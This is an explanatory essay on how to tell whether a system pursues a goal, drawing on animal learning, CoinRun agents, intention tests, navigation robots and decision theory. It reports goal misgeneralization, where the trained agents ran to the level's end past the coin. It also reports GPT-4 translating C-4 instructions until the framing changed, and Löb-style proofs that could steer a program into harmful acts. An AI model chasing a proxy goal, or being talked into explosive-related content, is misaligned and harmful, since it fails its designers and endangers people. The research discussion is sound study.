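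Later experimenters have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone game made people less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* claims that experimenters have repeatedly replicated the effect of long training in both animals and people. This overstates the evidence for people, since the studies it cites include the one that de Wit and colleagues twice failed to reproduce.

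### The coin and the end of the level

Two outcomes can occur together throughout training, as in a well-known machine learning case that used the video game CoinRun. In the game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. An agent whose only goal was to reach the end would have earned just as much, so the reward didn't favour either goal.

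Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still get past obstacles, so they remained competent in the new levels, but at something other than what their designers had wanted.

An agent running to the end will also pick up some coins by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues placed an invisible "coin" in the level and worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would get it. Their agents got the real coin more often than that, so it may have attracted them slightly. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It suggests that the difference might come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

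Later work also showed how to separate the two outcomes in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same result. They then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it went for coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one. In the 2023 paper, another agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without any information about rewards there.

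Moving the coin shows that the original agents' main goal wasn't to get the coin, but it doesn't show exactly what the goal was. It may have been to reach the end, touch the wall or just keep moving right. A level whose path doubled back to the left before the end would distinguish moving right from the other two goals.

### Intended and foreseen effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this way of separating outcomes to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

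In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the insurance at 100, the loss of the garage at −40, and his regret about the car at −5. Burning the garage is worth 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. We can now guarantee each result in turn, so that it happens even if he doesn't light the fire.

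| What we guarantee | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 0 | Burns it |
| The insurance pays out anyway | 55 | 100 | Leaves it |
| Alice's car is destroyed anyway | 55 | −5 | Burns it |

Bob intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He foresaw the loss of the car but didn't intend it, because he would still have reason to light the fire if the car were certain to be lost anyway. This test matches what lawyers call direct intent. A wider category, indirect intent, includes side effects that were almost certain, so Bob could still be held responsible for the loss of the car.

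The definition counts the steps toward a goal as intended. If a robot fetching coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off, it intends all three, since it would skip any of them that was guaranteed to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only for what they lead to. To find out which outcome the robot wants for its own sake, we would still have to test what it pursues when the steps no longer lead to coffee.

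People often have several reasons for doing something. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 5 to her, the donation costs 7 and being on the mailing list is worth nothing. Giving is then worth 15 − 7 = 8. If we guaranteed her one of the benefits whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth 5, so she would still give. If we guaranteed any two, keeping it would be worth 10, so she would stop.

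Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make another action just as good. In this example, each set is a pair of benefits. Each of the three benefits belongs to at least one pair, so Alice intends all three. The newsletter belongs to none, because removing it from a set would never make a difference.

This calculation requires knowing what Alice values. Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy when that outcome was guaranteed, again using the smallest sets. They prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent that adopts the best policy after any change and never switches without a gain. The behavioural version doesn't mention utilities or desires, so a reductionist could use it to say that the cat intends to catch a mouse without relying on a further notion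 of purpose. Contingency degradation comes close to testing this kind of intention, because it guarantees that a rat will get its pellets without pressing.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to the CoinRun agents. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of the original agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with varied coin positions did stop heading for the end, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

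The test can go wrong if guaranteeing the outcome also changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so the model may only then have recognised what it was translating, or may have given more weight to avoiding harm. A better test would mention C-4 in both requests and vary only whether the user already knew how to make it.

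### How far tests can narrow the candidates

A few well-chosen tests can eliminate most of a fixed list of candidate goals. If there are 1,000 candidates and each test eliminates half of those that remain, ten tests would leave about one, because 1,000 / 2¹⁰ is roughly 1. But there may be no practical test that splits the list so evenly, and animals are inconsistent enough that we would have to repeat each test many times.

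The list of possible goals is much longer if it includes combinations of outcomes. If a system might care about any of 20 outcomes, its reasons for acting could be any of 2²⁰ − 1 sets of them, which is more than a million. Ward and colleagues say that checking all the relevant sets is infeasible in practice even for CoinRun.

A bigger problem is that however many tests we run, someone can invent a goal that fits all the results so far but predicts different behavior on the next test, such as "catch mice until Christmas, then look for cream". We dismiss that goal as contrived, but this assumes something about what goals are like that the tests don't establish. Even a preference for simple goals wouldn't have helped with CoinRun, where "reach the end" is no more contrived than "get the coin".

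Some candidate goals coincide in every circumstance. Catching a mouse always involves catching an animal with a mouse's DNA, so no test could show that the cat was after one and not the other. That uncertainty doesn't affect predictions of what the cat will do. Uncertainty matters more when two outcomes have coincided in every test but could later occur separately, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did. A careful claim about a system's goal therefore includes which alternatives the tests ruled out and which circumstances they covered. For example, we might say that in this house, with these mice, the cat is after mice and not the warm floor.

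Knowing how a system works can rule out candidate goals that no one has tested. A cat has no way of telling when it is Christmas, so its hunting can't depend on the date. If a rat can't smell, taste or see any difference between two kinds of pellet, it can't be pressing a lever to get one kind instead of the other.

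## Whether the system itself must know what would happen

To pursue some goals, a system must have certain information, such as how one kind of pellet differs from another. It is less clear whether it must also know what its actions would cause. The counterfactual definition concerns what a cat would do if the mouse ran left instead of right. The cat might predict the result of jumping each way, or it might follow a simple rule that works in both cases.

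### Doing what would work

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues) held that goal-directed behaviour occurs because it would bring about the goal. On this view, James's frog dives under the jar because diving would get it to the air from its position, which is already true before it moves. Taylor thought only evidence could decide whether human behaviour needs such explanations or whether mechanical ones are enough, and that there wasn't yet enough evidence.

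The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the idea more exact in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) and restated it in *Cognitive ethology* (1983). In his notation, an animal is A/G if its position and build are such that, if it soon does A, it will become G shortly afterwards. If G is breathing air, a frog in an open pail is rise/G and a frog under a jar is dive/G. We might then say that an animal has the goal G if, whenever an action within its power would make it G, it does that action.

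Bennett pointed out that no real animal meets this condition. Name any animal and any goal, he wrote, and he could rig a situation in which the animal gets what it wants only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. A hungry dog wouldn't do this unless something informed it that it would bring food. Bennett therefore required the animal to do the action whenever it has the information that the action would work. He called having this information "registration" and regarded belief as a more demanding kind of registration.

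The animal registers a conditional, "if I do this, I will get that", so on this account a system with a goal does need information about what would happen. But it may need very little. If a smell always comes from the side where the food is, smelling it on the left might be enough for a dog to register that going left would bring food, even if the dog doesn't compare left with right.

The danger is that every useful reflex would then count as pursuing a goal. Bennett's example is an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. Suppose we discover that it makes one particular movement whenever it detects one particular smell, and that this rule accounts for every escape we have seen. Bennett thinks we should then drop the goal from our explanation, because the mechanical rule is more basic. It makes no difference whether the animal was born with the rule or learned it.

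To find out, we have to vary both the evidence of a leopard and the means of escape. We could let the animal see or hear a leopard without smelling one, and put it where its usual movement wouldn't help. If it still escaped, perhaps after learning from a few trials, no single pairing of smell and movement would describe all the cases. The cases would share only the fact that there were signs of a leopard and the animal did something likely to get it away. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, allows that each fact we explain by thoughts and wants may also have a deeper explanation in chemistry. The goal is still worth mentioning if it groups events that the chemistry would leave separate.

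### A robot that follows walls

Some of the best evidence that a system can reach a goal without predicting anything comes from robotics. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) considered a point-sized robot moving on a plane among obstacles of any shape. The robot has its own coordinates and those of its target, detects obstacles only by touch, and holds a few numbers in memory. It can move straight towards the target, follow the edge of an obstacle, or stop.

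Their first procedure, Bug1, has three steps:

1. Go straight towards the target, and stop on reaching it. On touching an obstacle, record the place and go to step 2.
2. Turn left and follow the edge all the way round to that place, recording which point on the edge is nearest to the target.
3. Return to that nearest point by the shorter way round. If the straight line from there to the target runs into the same obstacle, stop, because no route exists. Otherwise go back to step 1.

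The robot stores the nearest point, how far it has gone round the edge, and how far it has gone since that point. It clears all three records when it meets another obstacle, so it never builds a map.

Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that Bug1 always reaches the target if a route exists, and otherwise stops after a finite time. The robot leaves each obstacle at a point nearer the target than where it first touched it, and meets the next obstacle nearer still, so it never returns to an obstacle it has left. Every obstacle it meets lies at least partly within its starting distance of the target. Lumelsky and Stepanov assume that there are only finitely many obstacles within any such distance, so the robot can meet only finitely many.

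The proof also limits the length of the journey. Let D be the straight-line distance from start to target, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the perimeters of the obstacles within distance D of the target. The robot goes once round each obstacle it meets and then at most halfway round again:

Bug1's path ≤ D + 1.5 × (p₁ + p₂ + ...)

A second procedure, Bug2, keeps returning to the original straight line from start to target. At an obstacle it turns left and follows the edge until it meets the line at a point that is nearer to the target and has a clear way forward. If the line crosses obstacle i nᵢ times, the robot passes any part of that obstacle's edge at most nᵢ/2 times:

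Bug2's path ≤ D + (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + ...)/2

Suppose the target is 100 metres due east, and a building that measures 20 metres from north to south and 10 metres from east to west stands in the way. The robot touches the building after 40 metres, at a point 5 metres from its southern end.

| Procedure | Straight parts | Around the building | Total | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug1 | 90 m | 80 m | 170 m | 190 m |
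| Bug2 | 90 m | 40 m | 130 m | 160 m |
| Shortest route, using a map | | | about 101 m | |

Bug2 turns left here and goes the long way round. It does worse on maze-like obstacles that the line crosses many times, because it may follow the same stretch of wall repeatedly.

Drawing a map while exploring wouldn't shorten the worst-case path much. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that for any procedure without complete information about the obstacles, there is a scene in which the path is at least about D plus the sum of the obstacles' perimeters. A robot that remembered everything it touched could therefore improve on Bug1's guarantee by at most half a perimeter per obstacle.

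Under the counterfactual definition, these robots are goal-directed over a very wide range of circumstances. If someone moved a wall, the robots would take a different route and still arrive. They also don't need a list of stored routes like the one for the small grid, which grew longer with every new kind of wall. Bug1 does compare two possible ways back to the nearest point, so it briefly has information about how long each would be. But it would still arrive if it always took the same way back, though it might then travel up to two perimeters per obstacle instead of one and a half. Bug2 makes no such comparison.

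The same is true of James's frog. In a tank so narrow that the frog could only move up, down, left and right, Bug2 would take it up to the glass, along the underside, down to the rim and out, without ever needing the information that the way out was down.

Bennett would probably not credit the robot with a goal. He thought that one mechanical generalisation, or perhaps even two or three, should replace an explanation by goals that covers the same events, and Bug1 has three steps. His standard seems too strict if, like Braithwaite, we use goals to predict where a system will end up without knowing how it gets there.

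One could also reply that Lumelsky and Stepanov had to know what would happen in order to design their procedures. The procedures rely on the fact that a closed curve divides a plane into an inside and an outside. In three dimensions, an obstacle has no single edge to follow, and there are infinitely many ways round it. The robot has no information about these facts, and nothing in it would change if the procedure stopped working.

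### Regret and the need for a causal model

The bug robot arrives, but it may take 170 metres over a journey of 101. Decision theorists measure such losses by regret:

regret = expected score of the best possible policy − expected score of the agent's policy

If the score is minus the distance travelled, Bug1's regret in the example is about 69 metres. An agent with low regret has to do nearly as well as possible, and that may require knowledge it wouldn't need just to arrive.

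In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent has low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment, we can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's policy alone. The model includes which variables affect which, and how strongly.

The proof works by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor labels patients as high-risk or low-risk, scoring 1 for each ill patient she labels high-risk and each healthy one she labels low-risk, and 0 otherwise. We want to learn from her labels how likely a patient is to be ill after taking a certain drug. The true figure, which we don't know, is 20%. We tell her that with probability q the next patient comes from a ward where everyone has taken the drug, and otherwise from a ward where everyone is ill. She can't examine the patient. The chance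 that the patient is ill is then:

0.2 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

| q | Chance that the patient is ill | Best label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | High-risk |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | High-risk |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | Low-risk |
| 1 | 0.20 | Low-risk |

An ideal doctor switches labels at q = 0.625. If x is the unknown chance of illness on the drug, the switch comes where q × (1 − x) = 1/2, so x = 1 − 1/(2q). Putting in 0.625 gives x = 0.2, a 20% chance of illness. We can do the same for patients who haven't taken the drug. If that gives a different figure, such as 60%, the drug affects the illness, and we draw an arrow from the drug to the illness. Richens and Everitt's full proof applies this method to all the causes of the agent's score, one variable at a time.

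A real doctor won't switch at exactly the right point. If her regret is never more than 0.08, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.575 and q = 0.675, so we could conclude only that the chance of illness on the drug is between about 13% and 26%. In general, when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

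The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's choice affects its score but not the environment. The doctor's label doesn't make anyone ill.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The agent has low regret under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a cause changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

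The agent also knows which change has occurred, although it cannot practise afterwards. Knowing the change makes the task easier, so an agent that had to discover it would need at least as much knowledge. The assumption about the agent's choice is the most restrictive, because it excludes frogs, mice and anything else that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. Richens and Everitt nevertheless expect the result to extend to them.

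### Recovering a model from the pursuit of many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do act on their surroundings. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A failure rate δ (delta) of at most 0.1, for example, means that the agent's chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the best possible chance, so an agent can do well even at a goal that is nearly impossible.

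The mouse on the ice shows how their proof works. When it chose a side, it ended up there with probability 0.75. Suppose we don't know this figure, but can set the mouse any goal we like. It will choose right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each try. Before starting, it must commit to landing on the right either more than r times or at most r times.

| r | Chance of more than r | Chance of at most r | Better goal |
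|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.47 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.76 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.94 | At most 9 |

An ideal mouse changes from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 8. Only a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84 would make it change there, so its choices have revealed roughly how slippery the ice is. With a hundred goes, they would narrow the range to about 0.744 to 0.754. Richens and colleagues' algorithm does the same for every action in every state. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered figure is at most:

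√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a result with a probability of 0.75, this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

The agent in the last row achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would. If it can do that for goals with 5,000 steps, its policy still contains an accurate model.

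An agent that cares only about the result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Suppose a mouse wants to be in the right-hand square after one move, and goes right. If its choice is ideal, going right is at least as likely to get it there as going left, but either probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything about the size of any single probability from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is ideal.

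The proof assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, where the agent can see everything and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and requires goals that offer a choice between only two sequences. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about failure rates. The recovered model's average error was still low, and fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

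Adapting to a changed environment can take more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a sailor has only seen the barometer fall and a storm arrive together. He can plan for any number of goals by expecting both or neither. But if someone tampers with the barometer, he needs to know that a low reading doesn't cause storms. Richens and colleagues point out that a model that predicts what follows each action may not show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. The counterfactual definition is mainly about changed circumstances, so it can require this additional knowledge of causes.

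Neither theorem shows that the agent uses its model. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions of both theorems, and we could recover a model from it by the same method. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. A reader who thinks knowing requires more than encoding a model can accept both proofs and still deny that the agent knows what would happen.

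Even so, these results are stronger than the theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which people often cite for the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and a regulator that always did the same thing would meet that requirement.

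### Why the bug robot is not a counterexample

The bug robot contains no map, yet it reaches its target in every scene that has a route, so it might seem to be a counterexample to both theorems.

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply if only arrival counts, because it assumes that no single policy is always best, and Bug1's rule is then the best possible policy in every scene. The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect its environment, but the robot's choices change where it is. If distance counts as well, the best route does depend on where the walls are, but then the robot has high regret, which it can't avoid without a map.

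Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that do well at many goals. The robot follows the same rule in every scene. If we could recover a map of the walls from that rule, the same map would have to be correct in every scene, which is impossible. So by their theorem, the robot must do badly at some goals. For example, suppose north is open, south is blocked, and the goal is to have moved either north or south by the next step. An agent that had learned the scene would go north. The robot could only guess, because it finds out about a wall only by touching it.

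How much a system needs to know therefore depends on what we require of it. Following a fixed rule can be enough for a system to reach one kind of outcome eventually, whatever the obstacles. A system that has to reach its goal quickly, weigh risks or take up new goals needs information about what its actions would cause. Anyone who can set it enough tasks can infer that information from its behaviour.

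### Conditionals about one's own choice

An agent that reasons about what its actions would cause has to consider actions it won't take. People do this without much trouble, but it is hard to say how a program with complete information about itself should do it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it gets whatever it takes. It has its own source code and a full description of the situation. It looks for a proof of a statement that says how much each choice would bring, then makes the choice with the higher figure. It ought to take the ten, but it may instead find a proof of the following statement, P:

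P: if the program takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0.

In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and logicians call such a conditional vacuous. If the program takes the five, it doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is vacuously true.

It remains to show that the program could prove P in the first place. A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 makes this possible. It applies to formal systems that are strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The argument then runs as follows:

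1. Suppose P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The program gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The program doesn't take the ten, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this much, because it has its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program can find the proof, and if it does so before finding a better one, it takes the five.

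The program has proved a conditional that is true only because the program doesn't take the ten, and has used it as if it were a counterfactual. The counterfactual "If it had taken the ten, it would have got 0" is false, since the ten-dollar bill was there to take.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives an even shorter version. Suppose that whenever a program finds a proof that it will take an action, it takes that action, and that it can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem then implies that for any action, there is a proof that the program will take it, so an adversary could make it do something harmful just by showing it the right proof.

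Agents that don't search for proofs can have this problem too. *Embedded Agency* describes a general pattern in which an agent wrongly judges an action to be bad, so it never takes the action and never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake. For example, a rat that wrongly expects a shock at the end of one path will avoid that path and keep expecting the shock. Unlike the rat's belief about the path, which is false, the program's conclusion comes true because the program acts on it.

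### Proposed answers

*Embedded Agency* argues that keeping the program from ever being certain what it will do often doesn't help. A program that is 95% sure it is facing the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same argument within that 95%.

Another answer is to have the program check, before choosing, whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and take that action if it can. *Achilles Heels* describes this as a form of diagonalization, in which something does the opposite of what has been proved about its behavior. This blocks step 3, because if the program could prove that it would take the five, it could also prove that it wouldn't take the ten, and so it would take the ten. As long as its reasoning is consistent, it never finds such a proof, and it can't dismiss the ten as something it won't choose. The drawback is that if the program accepted a faulty proof that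 it wouldn't walk off a cliff, it would walk off the cliff.

One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the assumptions about knowledge and belief that lead to Löb's theorem. One of them is that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem and argues that they still describe human-like knowledge and belief reasonably well.

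Löb's theorem can also lead to good choices. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers programs that can read each other's code before playing a game in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so both cooperate. What the other program would do has a definite answer here, in terms of what each program can prove. The paper treats the logic of provability as a framework for counterfactual reasoning between programs, but that framework alone doesn't let a program work out what would happen if it did something its own code rules out.

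Pearl's method seems to give the right answer. Let A be the value of the bill the program takes and M the money it gets, so M = A. An intervention sets A to 10, whether or not the code would ever produce that value, and M becomes 10. The program could reason this way if it treated its own choice as set from outside.

This works less well when something else depends on the same code. Suppose two copies of the program each have to choose a bill, and neither gets anything unless they choose the same one. If the other copy is going to take the five, intervening on one copy alone implies that taking the ten would bring nothing. But two copies with the same code and the same input can't choose differently. To work out what would happen if "the program" took the ten, we have to suppose that the code gives an output it doesn't give, which is logically impossible. *Embedded Agency* calls conditionals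 about such cases counterlogicals. Lewis's account makes all of them trivially true, so it can't be used to identify the ones an agent should rely on. Philosophers and computer scientists have no generally accepted account that can.

### Whether an outside test inherits the problem

A person testing the program from outside mostly avoids this difficulty. She changes the amounts on the bills, runs the program again and sees which it takes. Because she is changing the program's surroundings, she doesn't have to suppose that any code behaves differently than it does.

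Her results would also expose the fault. The argument for P never used the fact that the second bill was worth ten dollars, so a program that took the five for this reason would still take it if the other bill were worth a thousand. A similar vacuous argument could lead a program to take the ten, and that choice would look sensible until she replaced the five with a twenty. In both cases, the program's choice doesn't depend on how much money it would get.

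Sometimes she has to change the program's choice, as when we forced Romeo to walk straight at the wall. She can leave the code alone and cut the connection between the program and the arm that picks up the bill. If she then makes the arm take the ten, the program gets ten dollars, even though its code still outputs "five". With two copies of the program, she can hold one arm and watch what the other does, which is a possible situation.

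She can, however, misinterpret the program's behavior. A program that always takes the five behaves as if five-dollar bills were its goal, although its designers built it to get as much money as possible and its code still picks the higher of two figures. As with Köhler's dog at the fence, failing to reach a goal doesn't rule out having it. To find out whether the program's goal is money, she could give it tasks that don't require it to reason about its own choice, such as saying which of two bills somebody else should take.

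She would face the logical problem only if she tried to prove from the program's code what would happen if it took the ten, instead of running it. If the code takes the five, she could vacuously prove any answer, including that the program would get nothing and that it would get a million dollars. A program that used its own code to test whether it was goal-directed would have the same problem, unless it could run a copy of itself and observe what it does.

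## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Suppose one frog can escape from under a single jar but not from under three nested jars, while another can escape from both. Both frogs change their behaviour to reach the air, so both are goal-directed, but a yes-or-no definition can't express the difference between them. To measure that difference, we have to decide which circumstances to count, how much weight to give each, and how much credit to give a slow or incomplete recovery.

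### Counting and weighting circumstances

On the small grid, each of the five squares in column 3 could be open or blocked. We counted in how many of the 32 arrangements each system got past the column, giving every arrangement the same weight. Suppose instead that each square has some fixed chance of being blocked, independently of the others. The table shows how often each system would then get past column 3.

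| Chance that each square is blocked | Only steps nearer | Always round by row 1 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The system with one fixed detour succeeds almost as often as the one that searches when blocks are rare, but less than half as often when they are common. The systems are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the weights. Any definition that requires success in "a suitable proportion of cases" has the same problem.

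The searching system's score falls to 0.41 because most arrangements in the last row have no way through. If we left those arrangements out, the system would score 1 in every row. We would leave them out to measure how well it copes when arriving is possible, and keep them in to measure how often it arrives.

A natural choice is to weight circumstances by how often they occur. This suits predictions about ordinary conditions, but it can hide an important failure. A heating system that breaks down only in the coldest week of each decade would score about 0.998, even though its owner needs it most that week. Someone worried about such failures might use the system's worst result instead of its average.

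Two systems can also rank differently on speed and completeness. Suppose a draught cools two houses by 10 degrees. The first house's heating restores 9 degrees at a steady rate over an hour, then raises the temperature no further. The second's restores 1 degree an hour until it has restored all 10. We can compare them by adding up, hour by hour, how far each house is below its setting.

| Period | Fast but incomplete | Slow but complete |
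|---|---|---|
| First day | 28.5 degree-hours | 50 degree-hours |
| First week | 172.5 degree-hours | 50 degree-hours |

The first system is better over a day and the second over a week. Someone who wants a single number has to choose a period, just as they have to choose the weights.

### Comparing agents with devices

Another approach keeps the circumstances fixed and measures how well a goal explains what a system actually does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases a calculation on Dennett's intentional stance. It describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which can pick good Go moves without looking ahead, also follows a fixed rule, but describing it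 as trying to win is much simpler than writing out the huge list of numbers that make up the rule.

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible devices and the possible agents, and give each a weight.
2. Work out how probable the observed behaviour would be for each.
3. Take the weighted average over the devices, D, and over the agents, G.
4. Treat the two kinds as equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives:

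probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

Suppose we watch a mouse choose left or right twenty times, with the cheese in plain view on each side ten times. If the mouse is a device, it has one fixed chance of going right when the cheese is on the right and another when it is on the left. We treat every value of each chance as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability that it makes the same choice all ten times the cheese is on a given side, say always going right, is 1/11. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it has only one unknown chance, that of making the better choice. Averaged the same way, the probability of twenty good choices is 1/21.

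| Mouse | As a device (D) | As an agent that wants cheese (G) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 in 121 | 1 in 21 | 85% |
| Always goes right | 1 in 121 | 1 in 3.9 million | 0.003% |
| Tosses a coin, and goes each way five times for each position of the cheese | 1 in 7.7 million | 1 in 3.9 million | 66% |

The mouse that always goes right looks like a device because wanting cheese explains only half its choices. This result depends on which goals we consider. If we added "reach the right-hand square" and gave the two goals equal weight, the same mouse would have a 74% probability of being an agent.

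The coin-tossing mouse's 66% is misleading. A fair coin gives any sequence of twenty choices a probability of about 1 in a million, which is higher than either description gives the mouse's choices. The formula compares only an agent with a device, even when neither describes the behaviour well.

The calculation also needs the circumstances to vary. If the cheese were always on the right, the device would also have only one unknown number, and the two descriptions would give every sequence the same probability. We would get 50% for any mouse, however long we watched.

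Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which allowed about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent wanted one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The figures below are minus the natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability under each explanation, so a lower figure means a better explanation. A difference of 1 means the behaviour is about 2.7 times as probable under the better explanation.

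| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

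The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent, because few simple rules would have led it to such an awkward place. The triangle that switched from one balloon to another counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally. An agent with a fixed goal would have scored 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

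Following walls looks like the behavior of a device here, but Bug1, a robot that navigates by touch, follows walls for much of its journey. Someone who saw only that part could easily miss that the robot would reach its target in any scene with a route.

The result also depends on how we weight the descriptions. In principle, one could include every possible program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But one such program works out the best action for any goal, so describing an agent as a device would add at most a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. That could make nearly everything look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

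### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and his co-authors also ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they measure this by degree, with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Entropy here measures how unpredictable a choice is.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. We first choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then need to know what a mouse with this goal would do. Assuming that it always makes the best choice would leave out clumsy mice, so MacDermott considers every level of success a mouse could have. For each level, he takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. In this example, that behaviour has the following form:

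probability of an action = exp(β × its expected utility) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

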